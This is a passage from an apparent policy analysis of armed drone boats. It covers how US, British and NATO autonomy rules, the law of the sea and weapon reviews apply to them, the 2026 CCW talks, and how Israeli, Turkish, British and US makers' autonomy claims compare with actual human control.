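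Suppose an operator marks a particular frigate and the attack boat loses its link to the operator 5 km away. If the boat can reliably recognise that frigate, it resembles a homing missile that locks on after launch. The American directive treats such missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the selected target. The boat might meet that test if the frigate is the only warship at its berth, but might fail it in a harbour with six similar ships.

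If a commander approves an attack on "any warship in this area" and the boat chooses which one, the boat would count as an autonomous weapon under the American directive. It would have to finish the attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it couldn't, it would have to stop the attack or ask an operator for input. Without a link to an operator, it would have to stop.

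In Britain, whether human involvement counts as context-appropriate depends on the area and time in which the boat may attack. If an aircraft confirms that there are no civilian vessels within 5 km of a warship's berth, a civilian vessel travelling at 20 knots or less would need about eight minutes to reach it. That information would still be fairly good for a boat that must attack within five minutes or disarm itself. If the same boat could hunt for ten hours in the Strait of Hormuz, the person who set the limits would know almost nothing about the vessels it met. The first arrangement could plausibly count as context-appropriate involvement and the second should not, but the ministry has published no number that separates them.

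NATO's governability principle adds another problem, because nobody can deactivate a boat they can't contact. The boat would have to detect its own fault and disarm itself. Turkey's explosive boats will presumably need such a function to meet the principle, but their makers have not described one.

### Automatic guns and warnings to small boats

For decades, navies have used weapons that fire automatically. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many British and American warships, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once its crew switches it to automatic. In evidence on AI in weapon systems, Breeze (2023) described such systems as having autonomous features under a human operator, who makes or authorises the decision. The UK Ministry of Defence argues against constant supervision using a similar case, in which a ship might need to fire on a hypersonic missile faster than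 a person could react.

This argument works well for missile defence but doesn't extend easily to a boat guarding a port. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers 5 km in 17 seconds, while a speedboat doing 30 knots takes more than five minutes. A missile has nobody aboard and is hard to mistake for a ferry, but a speedboat may be carrying a family, and its slower approach gives the drone boat's operator time to check.

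The American directive exempts certain supervised weapons from senior review when they defend remotely piloted or autonomous vessels against "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. The exemption seems to cover an armed drone boat that shoots down an aerial drone, but probably not one that fires on a crewed speedboat.

Rules of engagement tell a crew when it may use force, and navies mostly keep them secret. In peacetime or a tense strait, a crew would normally warn an approaching boat before firing, for example by radio, loudspeaker, flare and then warning shots. Suppose the crew notices a speedboat 3 km from a tanker and allows 30 seconds for each of these four warnings. At 30 knots the speedboat covers about 1.9 km in those two minutes and is still 1.1 km from the tanker. The crew therefore has time for all four warnings, provided the drone boat carries the equipment and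 an operator is free to use it.

Self-defence also works differently when nobody is aboard. Sailors on a patrol boat may fire to save their own lives. If a speedboat threatens only an empty drone boat, the navy would lose only equipment, and killing someone to prevent that would be much harder to justify outside an armed conflict. Firing is easier to justify when the drone boat is guarding a crewed tanker, because it protects the tanker's crew. Rules written for crewed patrol boats would need to distinguish these situations, which software cannot do if it treats every fast approach as an attack.

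### Whether a drone boat is a warship

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a country's armed forces, carries external marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". A K3 Scout could meet the first three conditions fairly easily, but the fourth is harder because its crew is ashore in Portsmouth.

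On one reading, the operators ashore are the crew, since they control the vessel and are sailors under naval discipline. This is roughly the view in the US Navy's legal handbook, which accepts that a crew may control a vessel remotely. On a stricter reading, "manned" means that people are aboard, as everyone assumed when governments negotiated the text. The first reading is more persuasive for a boat that someone is steering than for one that has been out of contact for six hours.

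Government ships on non-commercial service are generally immune from seizure by other countries in peacetime even if they aren't warships, so Iran could not lawfully keep a British surveillance boat simply because nobody was aboard. Warship status matters more when the boat uses force, because the traditional law of naval warfare allows only warships to exercise belligerent rights, such as stopping and searching neutral merchant ships or attacking enemy ones. A navy that sent drone boats to enforce a blockade could therefore face a legal challenge even if a sailor approved every shot.

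A one-way attack boat may avoid the question, because a navy can treat it as a weapon launched from a warship or base, much like a torpedo. But a 1907 Hague convention might then apply. It forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target, and unanchored contact mines that do not become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Lawyers could argue about whether an explosive boat is a torpedo, but the rule's purpose fits well and suggests that a boat that loses its link and misses its target should disarm itself.

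### Treaty duties and weapon reviews

The four countries have accepted quite different treaties:

| Country | Law of the Sea Convention | Additional Protocol I | CCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Party | Party | Party |
| Israel | Not a party | Not a party | Party |
| Turkey | Not a party | Not a party | Party |
| United States | Not a party | Signed, not ratified | Party |

A country that hasn't joined the Law of the Sea Convention still can't decide for itself what counts as a warship. Israel and the United States haven't joined, but they are parties to a 1958 convention with nearly the same definition. Most lawyers also regard the definition as customary law, which binds countries even without a treaty.

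Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Of these four countries, only Britain has this duty by treaty. The United States has long reviewed its weapons under its own policy. Israel has said its military lawyers review new weapons. It is unclear how Turkey reviews its explosive boats. Under the 11 principles of 2019, countries should also review new weapons in line with their legal obligations.

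For a drone boat, reviewers first have to decide what counts as the weapon. A .50-calibre machine gun is old and lawful, but adding software that aims and fires it arguably creates a new means of warfare, and reviewers would need data on how often it hits the wrong target. They should probably review significant software updates as well.

The phrase "some or all circumstances" lets reviewers approve a weapon for some uses only. They could clear an attack boat for use against a closed naval base but not in a shipping lane, and the navy could program that boundary into the boat. Reviewers assess the weapon in general, so a commander must still judge each attack, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Britain doesn't normally publish its reviews, so outsiders can't check whether a particular boat has been reviewed.

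### The 2026 talks

The Geneva group of experts spent years on a text that could become the basis for an international agreement. Much of the argument is about when people must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that during a 2025 consultation the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks its target, or whether people can exercise it beforehand. The same question arises at sea when an attack boat selects a ship to attack after losing its link.

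The group adopted a report in September 2026. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) called it heavily watered down. According to Travers's *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the CCW's review conference would then consider what might form the basis of a future agreement.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. At its midpoint, 98 countries supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support, but the CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

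Løvold describes how the wording weakened over the last two days. Earlier drafts proposed to "negotiate" a "protocol", while later ones proposed an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, a version still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

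In its final decision, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not specify what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that drafting will continue until 2028 and that the experts will recommend whether to make the result binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Løvold's newsletter clearly favours a treaty, but the accounts agree that the conference did not start treaty negotiations. National policies will therefore remain the most specific rules for armed drone boats for at least the next two years, unless a group of countries writes a treaty elsewhere.

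### Flexible wording or a binding rule

The best argument for flexible wording is that one level of control doesn't suit every weapon at sea. Requiring a person to approve every shot would stop a warship from using Phalanx automatically against a salvo of missiles. A technical definition could also go out of date or lead designers to work around it, as the UK Ministry of Defence argues. The open sea is arguably one of the easier places to rely on limits set in advance, because a frigate is large and distinctive and civilians can be many miles away.

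The best objection to flexible wording is that a rule without a threshold is hard to break. In an article summarised by the Norwegian peace research institute PRIO, Jovana Davidovic argues that most proposals rely on vague calls for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment". She wants policymakers to specify the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. An operator may be able to pick the right ship, for example, but not to notice a software fault or stop the attack. Flexible wording lets a ministry describe any one of these roles as human involvement and overlook the others.

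Supporters of a binding rule point out that national policies can change quickly, as the American memorandum of June 2026 shows, and that they bind only the country that wrote them. A treaty could ban the clearest abuses, such as using a boat to hunt people or crewed vessels over a wide area without supervision, and still permit automatic missile defence. It would also give Israel and Turkey, which have no detailed public rules, a standard that others could hold them to.

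The most serious objection is that nobody could easily check compliance. Inspectors can count mines or cluster bombs, but they can't see whether a boat's software waits for approval, and an update could change that overnight. Russia may also refuse to join, and governments that fear a war with it would be reluctant to give up a weapon that keeps working through jamming.

That objection is a better argument against relying on a treaty alone than against having one. Governments that keep flexible wording could make that wording much easier to judge by publishing the longest time and largest area that one approval may cover, and by requiring each boat to record what its operator saw and approved. A navy could keep the settings for each mission secret and still publish the upper limits.

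## How claims of autonomy compare with practice

Public evidence about drone boats ranges from sales brochures to combat footage. The scale below sorts it into six levels, with the maker having less control over the conditions at each successive level.

| Rung | Who or what sets the conditions | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Brochure | Nothing has happened yet | What the maker wants to sell |
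| Staged demonstration | The maker | The boat worked at least once |
| Naval exercise | The navy, usually with a script | Sailors can use the boat alongside other forces |
| Acceptance into service | The navy, against a specification | The boat met the navy's requirements, or the navy waived some |
| Sustained operation | Weather, traffic and wear | The boat keeps working for months |
| Combat | An enemy | The boat works when someone is trying to stop it |

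The scale measures how demanding a test was, so a boat under full remote control can reach the highest level. A higher level also isn't always stronger evidence of a particular ability. The American Corsairs hit a dock at Bandar Abbas after aircraft had destroyed nearby defences, which is weaker evidence of good collision avoidance than a month of patrols in a busy strait would be.

The next table gives the highest rung that public evidence supports for each boat, with the kind of control people had.

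| Boat | Steering | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Protector and Sea Knight (Israel) | Sustained operation, mostly by remote control | Guns in service, missiles fired in trials; an operator fires |
| Seagull (Israel) | Navy acceptance test, then occasional use; remote or by software | Staged torpedo launch |
| Katana (Israel) | Brochure, plus very small orders | Brochure |
| ULAQ (Turkey) | Acceptance into service; remote or by software | Missiles in a naval exercise, gun in makers' tests; an operator fires |
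| Marlin (Turkey) | Acceptance into service; remote or by software | Missile, torpedo and mine trials; operators launched the missile |
| Pirana (Turkey) | Naval exercise; final steering unclear | Same attack run |
| Tufan and Yaktu (Turkey) | Brochure, plus sea trials that Tufan's builder reports | Brochure |
| K3 Scout (Britain) | Acceptance into service; operators ashore | No weapon known |
| BAE's P38 test boat (Britain) | Staged demonstration; software steers | Staged demonstration; operator approves, software aims and fires |
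| Corsair (US) | Combat; who or what steered is undisclosed | Same attack |
| Magura (Ukraine) | Combat; mostly steered by live video | Same attacks |

Janes reported that the Israeli Navy had carried out a sea acceptance test of the Seagull drone boat with a dipping sonar, so the test provides little evidence about the boat's weapons.

The boats with the most reliable records are mostly ones that people steer and fire remotely. The most automated firing took place in BAE's trial, which is only slightly stronger evidence than a sales brochure.

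### Israel's change of course

The Israeli Navy used armed drone boats for more than a decade, largely gave them up in 2020, and is now investing in uncrewed boats again.

Sources give different dates for the Protector's entry into service. Shephard Media's *Israeli USV programme hits the rocks* dates its operational service from 2004. Lieutenant Colonel M., a former submarine commander writing in the Israeli military journal *Ma'arachot*, gives 2008, and DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, gives 2012. These dates may mark different milestones. Naval Technology reported in 2009 that the Protector and a second, unnamed type had seen action in the blockade of Gaza earlier that year, and quoted a source who said the navy would "soon declare both systems operational". Naval Technology did not say that either boat fired at anyone.

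In 2016, the Israeli Navy planned to deploy a new generation of its drone boats by mid-2017, with Rafael's remote-control equipment on an American-built combat craft, according to Defense News' *Israel Navy Readies for Third-Generation USV* (2016).

In 2020 the navy, which preferred crewed boats, ended its work with Rafael on the Protector. Lieutenant Colonel M. writes that the boat fell short of the specification, especially in manoeuvring, performance in rough seas, energy and endurance. None of these faults concerns the gun or the steering software, and better software would not have kept a 9 m boat steady in a winter sea. Egozi's *Israeli Unmanned Surface Vessels Struggle to Gain Navy and Export Traction* quotes a naval source as saying that the results of a long evaluation "were not enough to go for full deployment".

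Shephard Media reported that the navy had ended its whole programme of drone boat patrols, armed and unarmed, and had no other plans for surface drones. The halt may not have been complete. DIMSE cites a 2020 report that the navy would keep using drone boats against submarines and mines, and October 2022 television footage of Protectors operating near the gas rigs by the Lebanese border.

The other Israeli boats sold poorly in Israel. The navy began leasing Seagull in 2018, according to JNS's *As underwater threats proliferate, autonomous Israeli sea vessel stands guard*. By the time Lieutenant Colonel M. wrote, in late 2022 or after, the navy no longer used the boat routinely and leased one when needed. IsraelDefense's *Assessment* reports that the military bought at least one and assumes that the navy used it in the war that began in October 2023. This assumption is reasonable but doesn't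 show that the navy used the boat.

Egozi describes domestic and foreign orders for both Seagull and Katana as very small. Janes reported that Elbit won contracts worth $56 million from an Asia-Pacific navy, but the sum also covered sonars for that navy's corvettes, and Elbit did not disclose the number of boats. The Jerusalem Post's *The unmanned fighting boats that will patrol Israel's shores* covered Katana's unveiling in 2014. Lieutenant Colonel M. describes Katana as a product for export.

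Technical faults were only part of the explanation. Lieutenant Colonel M. compares the entire Israeli Navy to a single American task force, and argues that developing drone boats could be wasteful for such a small fleet if it doesn't plan to give up any crewed ships. The navy runs operations from a central headquarters and gives commanders at sea little independence, which makes it hard to hand them a group of drone boats. In a joint exercise off Eilat in September 2022, only the Americans brought uncrewed vessels.

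Two commanders of the navy disagreed about how much the boats mattered. Eli Sharvit expected them to do side tasks. David Saar Salama expected their development to speed up, but he stressed keeping a person in the loop and favoured remote control over full autonomy, at least for now.

### When the new patrols began

The military later announced that the navy had begun operating uncrewed vessels in Israel's economic waters, which contain its gas fields. The best-supported date is May 2025, because Globes' *Israel Navy deploys unmanned submarines to protect gas rigs*, published on 27 May 2025, reported the deployment as new "in recent weeks". Ynet, citing Bloomberg, gives May 2024, which is probably an error. Undated copies of the statement are still online and could easily be mistaken for a new announcement in spring 2026.

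The type of vessel is harder to establish. The statement, as quoted in Ynetnews' *IDF*, refers only to unmanned vessels that monitor shipping. Globes called them underwater vehicles, The Jerusalem Post titled its report *IDF announces deployment of new 'drone boats'*, and CTech's *Israel deploys unmanned naval vessels to bolster maritime defense* called them "autonomous boats". The photographs and the CTech account make surface boats more likely, but not certain.

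The translations also differ on a more important point, how the military uses the vessels' information. Ynetnews says the military uses it for "threat analysis and force deployment", while CTech says the military uses it to "analyze threats and use force". Both presumably translate the same Hebrew phrase. In both versions the boats supply information, and neither mentions a weapon aboard.

Interest has grown since. In August 2026 Ynet reported that Yaron Sarig, who heads the defence ministry's AI and autonomy office, had confirmed more investment in sea drones without giving budget figures. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, counted ten small Israeli drone boats.

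A month later, the military said its navy was becoming a semi-autonomous force and might eventually be almost fully autonomous, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s Navy is preparing for a future with robot-operated ships*. The navy is making this change because it wants more ships but doesn't expect to get more sailors, so each ship will need a smaller crew. At one stage, soldiers would handle only maintenance and safety while machines ran most other systems. It is unclear whether "most other systems" includes weapons, and the newspaper found no date for swarms at sea. As a plan for the future of the whole fleet, this is poor evidence of what Israel's ten small boats can do today.

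### What Turkey has delivered

Turkish companies announce boats in quick succession, and some reach the navy. ULAQ entered Turkish service about five years after its first missile firing. Testing can be much quicker. Aselsan and Sefine unveiled the Mir in November 2022 (Bekdil, 2022, *Turkey unveils MIR naval surface drone for fighting submarines*), and the boat launched a torpedo the following April.

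The explosive boats are at an earlier stage. Yaylali described a decision to buy about 100 of them, while Quwa reported in its headline that Turkey was ordering them. There is no public record of a delivery. Admiral Tatlıoğlu said the navy was adding attack boats to its inventory, but he may have meant older types.

Pirana, the boat that made an attack run in front of the admiral in October, is not part of that purchase, and its maker, MKE, is not among the suppliers. The run is therefore evidence that the Turkish navy can use an explosive boat, but not that Tufan, Yaktu or Havelsan's unnamed design works.

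Pirana's run took place on what TRT Haber's *Milli deniz sistemleri TURNAs-2026'da nefes kesti* calls the exercise's distinguished observer day, when the navy showed its uncrewed systems to guests, which makes it closer to a staged demonstration than to a test that might fail. Denizkurdu-I, the larger exercise, involved about 100 naval vessels, 50 aircraft and 14,000 people across four seas, according to Warsight. Those totals cover the whole force and don't show how much the drone boats did. Warsight's analysis takes explosive boats as already demonstrated and focuses on whether ships, aircraft and drones can work as one force.

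In October 2026, Naval News' *HAVELSAN Demonstrates Coordinated Unmanned Air and Maritime Operations* (2026) carried a Havelsan press release about a staged demonstration in which a small aerial drone took off from a boat and dropped a 60 mm mortar round on a target. In November, MKE showed a Pirana with launch tubes for aerial drones at a trade fair near Paris. Lariosa's *Türkiye's MKE Debuts PIRANA Armed USV Variant with Drone Payload* (2026) says the boat "will enable" swarm operations, but this capability has so far only been advertised.

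### What the companies claim and what operators do

The second column below gives the companies' claims or reporters' descriptions of them. The third column describes what people do, using the same account where possible.

| Company | Claim | What operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Rafael | "First-ever" missile firing from an operational boat of this kind; "combat proven" | Steer the Protector and fire its weapons remotely |
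| Elbit Systems | Seagull can make "fully autonomous patrols" (JNS) | Choose how much to do themselves |
| Israel Aerospace Industries | Katana has autonomous navigation and collision avoidance | Control it "from afar" (The Jerusalem Post) |
| Ares and Meteksan | ULAQ has an "autonomy package" (The Maritime Executive) | Fire its gun by remote control |
| Aselsan and Sefine | Mir can run autonomously (Bekdil) | Can also steer it remotely or from aboard |
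| Havelsan | The boat "navigated autonomously" (Naval News) | Control the attack on the target |
| Kraken | K3 Scout is an autonomous boat that can switch to strike | Royal Navy operators steer it from ashore; no weapon known |
| BAE Systems | "Autonomous" control of boat and gun (Bahtic) | Identify the target and approve the attack |

In most rows, "autonomous" describes the steering and a person still controls the weapon, so the claims are often accurate but narrower than they sound. BAE's claim is the exception, because its software aims and fires the weapon.

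"Fully autonomous" can also describe a mode that operators rarely use. Elbit Systems' *The Sea is Changing, Defense is Catching Up* lists full remote control, supervised autonomous missions, and fully autonomous execution "such as in emergency conditions". A buyer who hears only that the boat is fully autonomous would get a misleading idea of an ordinary patrol.

Claims of **"AI"** are harder to test because the term can mean almost any software. BAE's claim that its camera system recognises 14 listed types of object is useful because a navy could show the camera each type and count the mistakes. STM's promise of "AI-enabled mission execution" for Yaktu doesn't specify anything a navy could measure.

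"Swarm" has at least four meanings. In Turkey's purchase it means four boats that share tasks. Off Scotland it meant five Rattlers with human pilots, and on the new Pirana it means aerial drones. In Rafael's 2018 demonstration for NATO, it meant an enemy force played by Israeli patrol boats, Defense Update reported. Only the Turkish plan mentions boats coordinating themselves.

Whether a claimed "first" is accurate usually depends on how it is qualified. IsraelDefense's *Rafael Completes First-Ever Missile Firing from its "Protector" USV* (2017) called the shot the first from an "operational, remote-controlled" boat, which does not rule out earlier shots from prototypes. In 2025, the Israeli military claimed a first deployment in economic waters, which is hard to reconcile with the Protectors filmed near the gas rigs in 2022 unless the military meant a new kind of vessel.

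The Royal Navy's 1st Autonomous Squadron is named after its equipment. At the ceremony that created the squadron, operators steered the boats from a control hub. The name is reasonable for a unit that will test more automated boats, but it doesn't show that the current ones run themselves.

### Why claims drift upward

Export is the most obvious motive. Singsit (2026) reported in *Aselsan, ASMAR unveil jointly developed KAUX USV in Chile* that Aselsan and the Chilean state shipbuilder ASMAR unveiled the KAUX drone boat at a trade show in Chile in December 2026. Yeni Akit linked the new ULAQ attack boat to a Turkish push into Saudi Arabia. Egozi wrote in *European Navy Expresses Interest in Elbit’s Seagull Autonomous USV* that Elbit was preparing to show Seagull to several European navies. An Elbit source called the Hormuz crisis "the utmost proof" that navies need such systems. The crisis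 is evidence of demand for mine-hunting, but it does not show how well Seagull hunts mines.

A company may also keep promoting a boat after a navy has lost confidence in it. *Euronaval Online 2020* (Army Recognition, 2020) reports that Rafael was presenting the Protector as "combat-proven" in October 2020. The Israeli Navy dropped the boat that same year for failing to meet its specification. Rafael's claim may have been true, because a boat can serve in a blockade and still perform poorly in rough water, but a foreign buyer would also want to know about the navy's decision.

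Budgets also give manufacturers and navies a reason to overstate autonomy. An Elbit source told JNS that a navy could send an uncrewed 12 m boat in place of a $100 million minehunter with 60 people aboard. The comparison omits the operators ashore, the mother ship and the maintenance crew. When navies request ships they cannot staff, promising autonomy makes the request look affordable.

Much of the gap between claims of autonomy and practice can arise without any motive to exaggerate. After the Bandar Abbas strike, US Central Command referred to "one-way attack surface drones", as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026). The headline *US deploys autonomous ‘suicide boats’ in combat for first time* (Crissy, 2026) added "autonomous", though the command had not said who or what steered the boats. The Maritime Executive introduced Dstl's MAST-13 as a boat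 that could defeat threats "all by itself", then reported that the trial included remote operation of its loudspeaker.

Sources can report plans as facts in the same way. DIMSE's entry on the Protector states that the Israeli Navy had integrated a third generation by 2016, but the Defense News article it cites described only a plan to do so.

Secrecy makes such errors hard to correct. Shephard Media could not give the number of Protectors in service, and Israel's defence ministry will not disclose what it spends. When navies publish so little, the manufacturer's brochure becomes the main source, and later articles repeat it.

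### Why weapon autonomy may be understated

Companies have an incentive to exaggerate how well a boat steers itself, because it helps them win sales and funding, but they have good reasons to understate the autonomy of its weapons. A company that advertised a gun boat able to choose and kill its own targets would invite protests and might lose customers whose governments require human control. American programme managers also have an incentive to describe a weapon as semi-autonomous, since that normally exempts it from senior review.

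Navies may also have a military reason to keep a drone boat's autonomy secret. If an enemy believes that jamming will disarm the boat, it may rely on jamming. A navy whose boat can attack without a communications link would gain from not correcting that belief.

The human approval step may also be only a software setting. In simplified form, a gun like the one in BAE's trial fires when three conditions are true:

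fire = target tracked AND aim good AND operator has approved

An engineer could remove the third condition, or let the software that classifies targets set it to true, without changing the gun, camera or motors. BAE may have protected the condition against such changes, but it has not published how.

Elbit's account of mine disposal shows that human approval can be optional in a real product. Seagull sends a small underwater robot to attach an explosive charge to a suspected mine. According to JNS, Elbit recommends that a person enter the loop at that stage, "though this is not necessary to complete the mission". This is much less troubling than a gun firing on a speedboat without approval, because a mine has nobody aboard. But the Elbit source also said that navies can choose the level of human involvement "as they see fit", and the boat can carry machine guns and torpedoes. It is unclear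 whether navies have the same choice for those weapons.

Elbit says Seagull becomes fully autonomous in "emergency conditions". The most likely emergency for a drone boat is a lost link, during which nobody can approve a shot. Elbit may mean only that the boat steers itself home, which would be sensible, but it does not say what the weapon does.

Dstl's software could already launch non-lethal devices in 2022. Moving from a device that stops a propeller to a machine gun raises major legal and ethical issues, but requires a smaller change in engineering.

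The best reason to doubt that allied navies secretly use guns that fire without human approval is that the mistakes would be hard to hide. The software lacks good judgment, so a port patrol boat that fired without approval would soon shoot at fishermen and other harmless people. This argument is much weaker for an explosive boat sent to attack a warship in an enemy harbour, where nearly everything afloat may be a lawful target and the explosion destroys most of the evidence.

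None of the public accounts covered here shows an Israeli, Turkish or British drone boat firing a lethal weapon without a person's approval. This is some evidence that the gun boats require such approval, because navies have used them for years near civilian traffic, but it is weaker evidence for the explosive boats, which are new and which their makers describe vaguely.

A navy could make its assurances more credible by wiring the trigger through a separate circuit that closes only on an operator's signal. Even then, software at the control station could send that signal. Inspectors would need to see the circuit, the station's software, and a log of who changed the settings and when.
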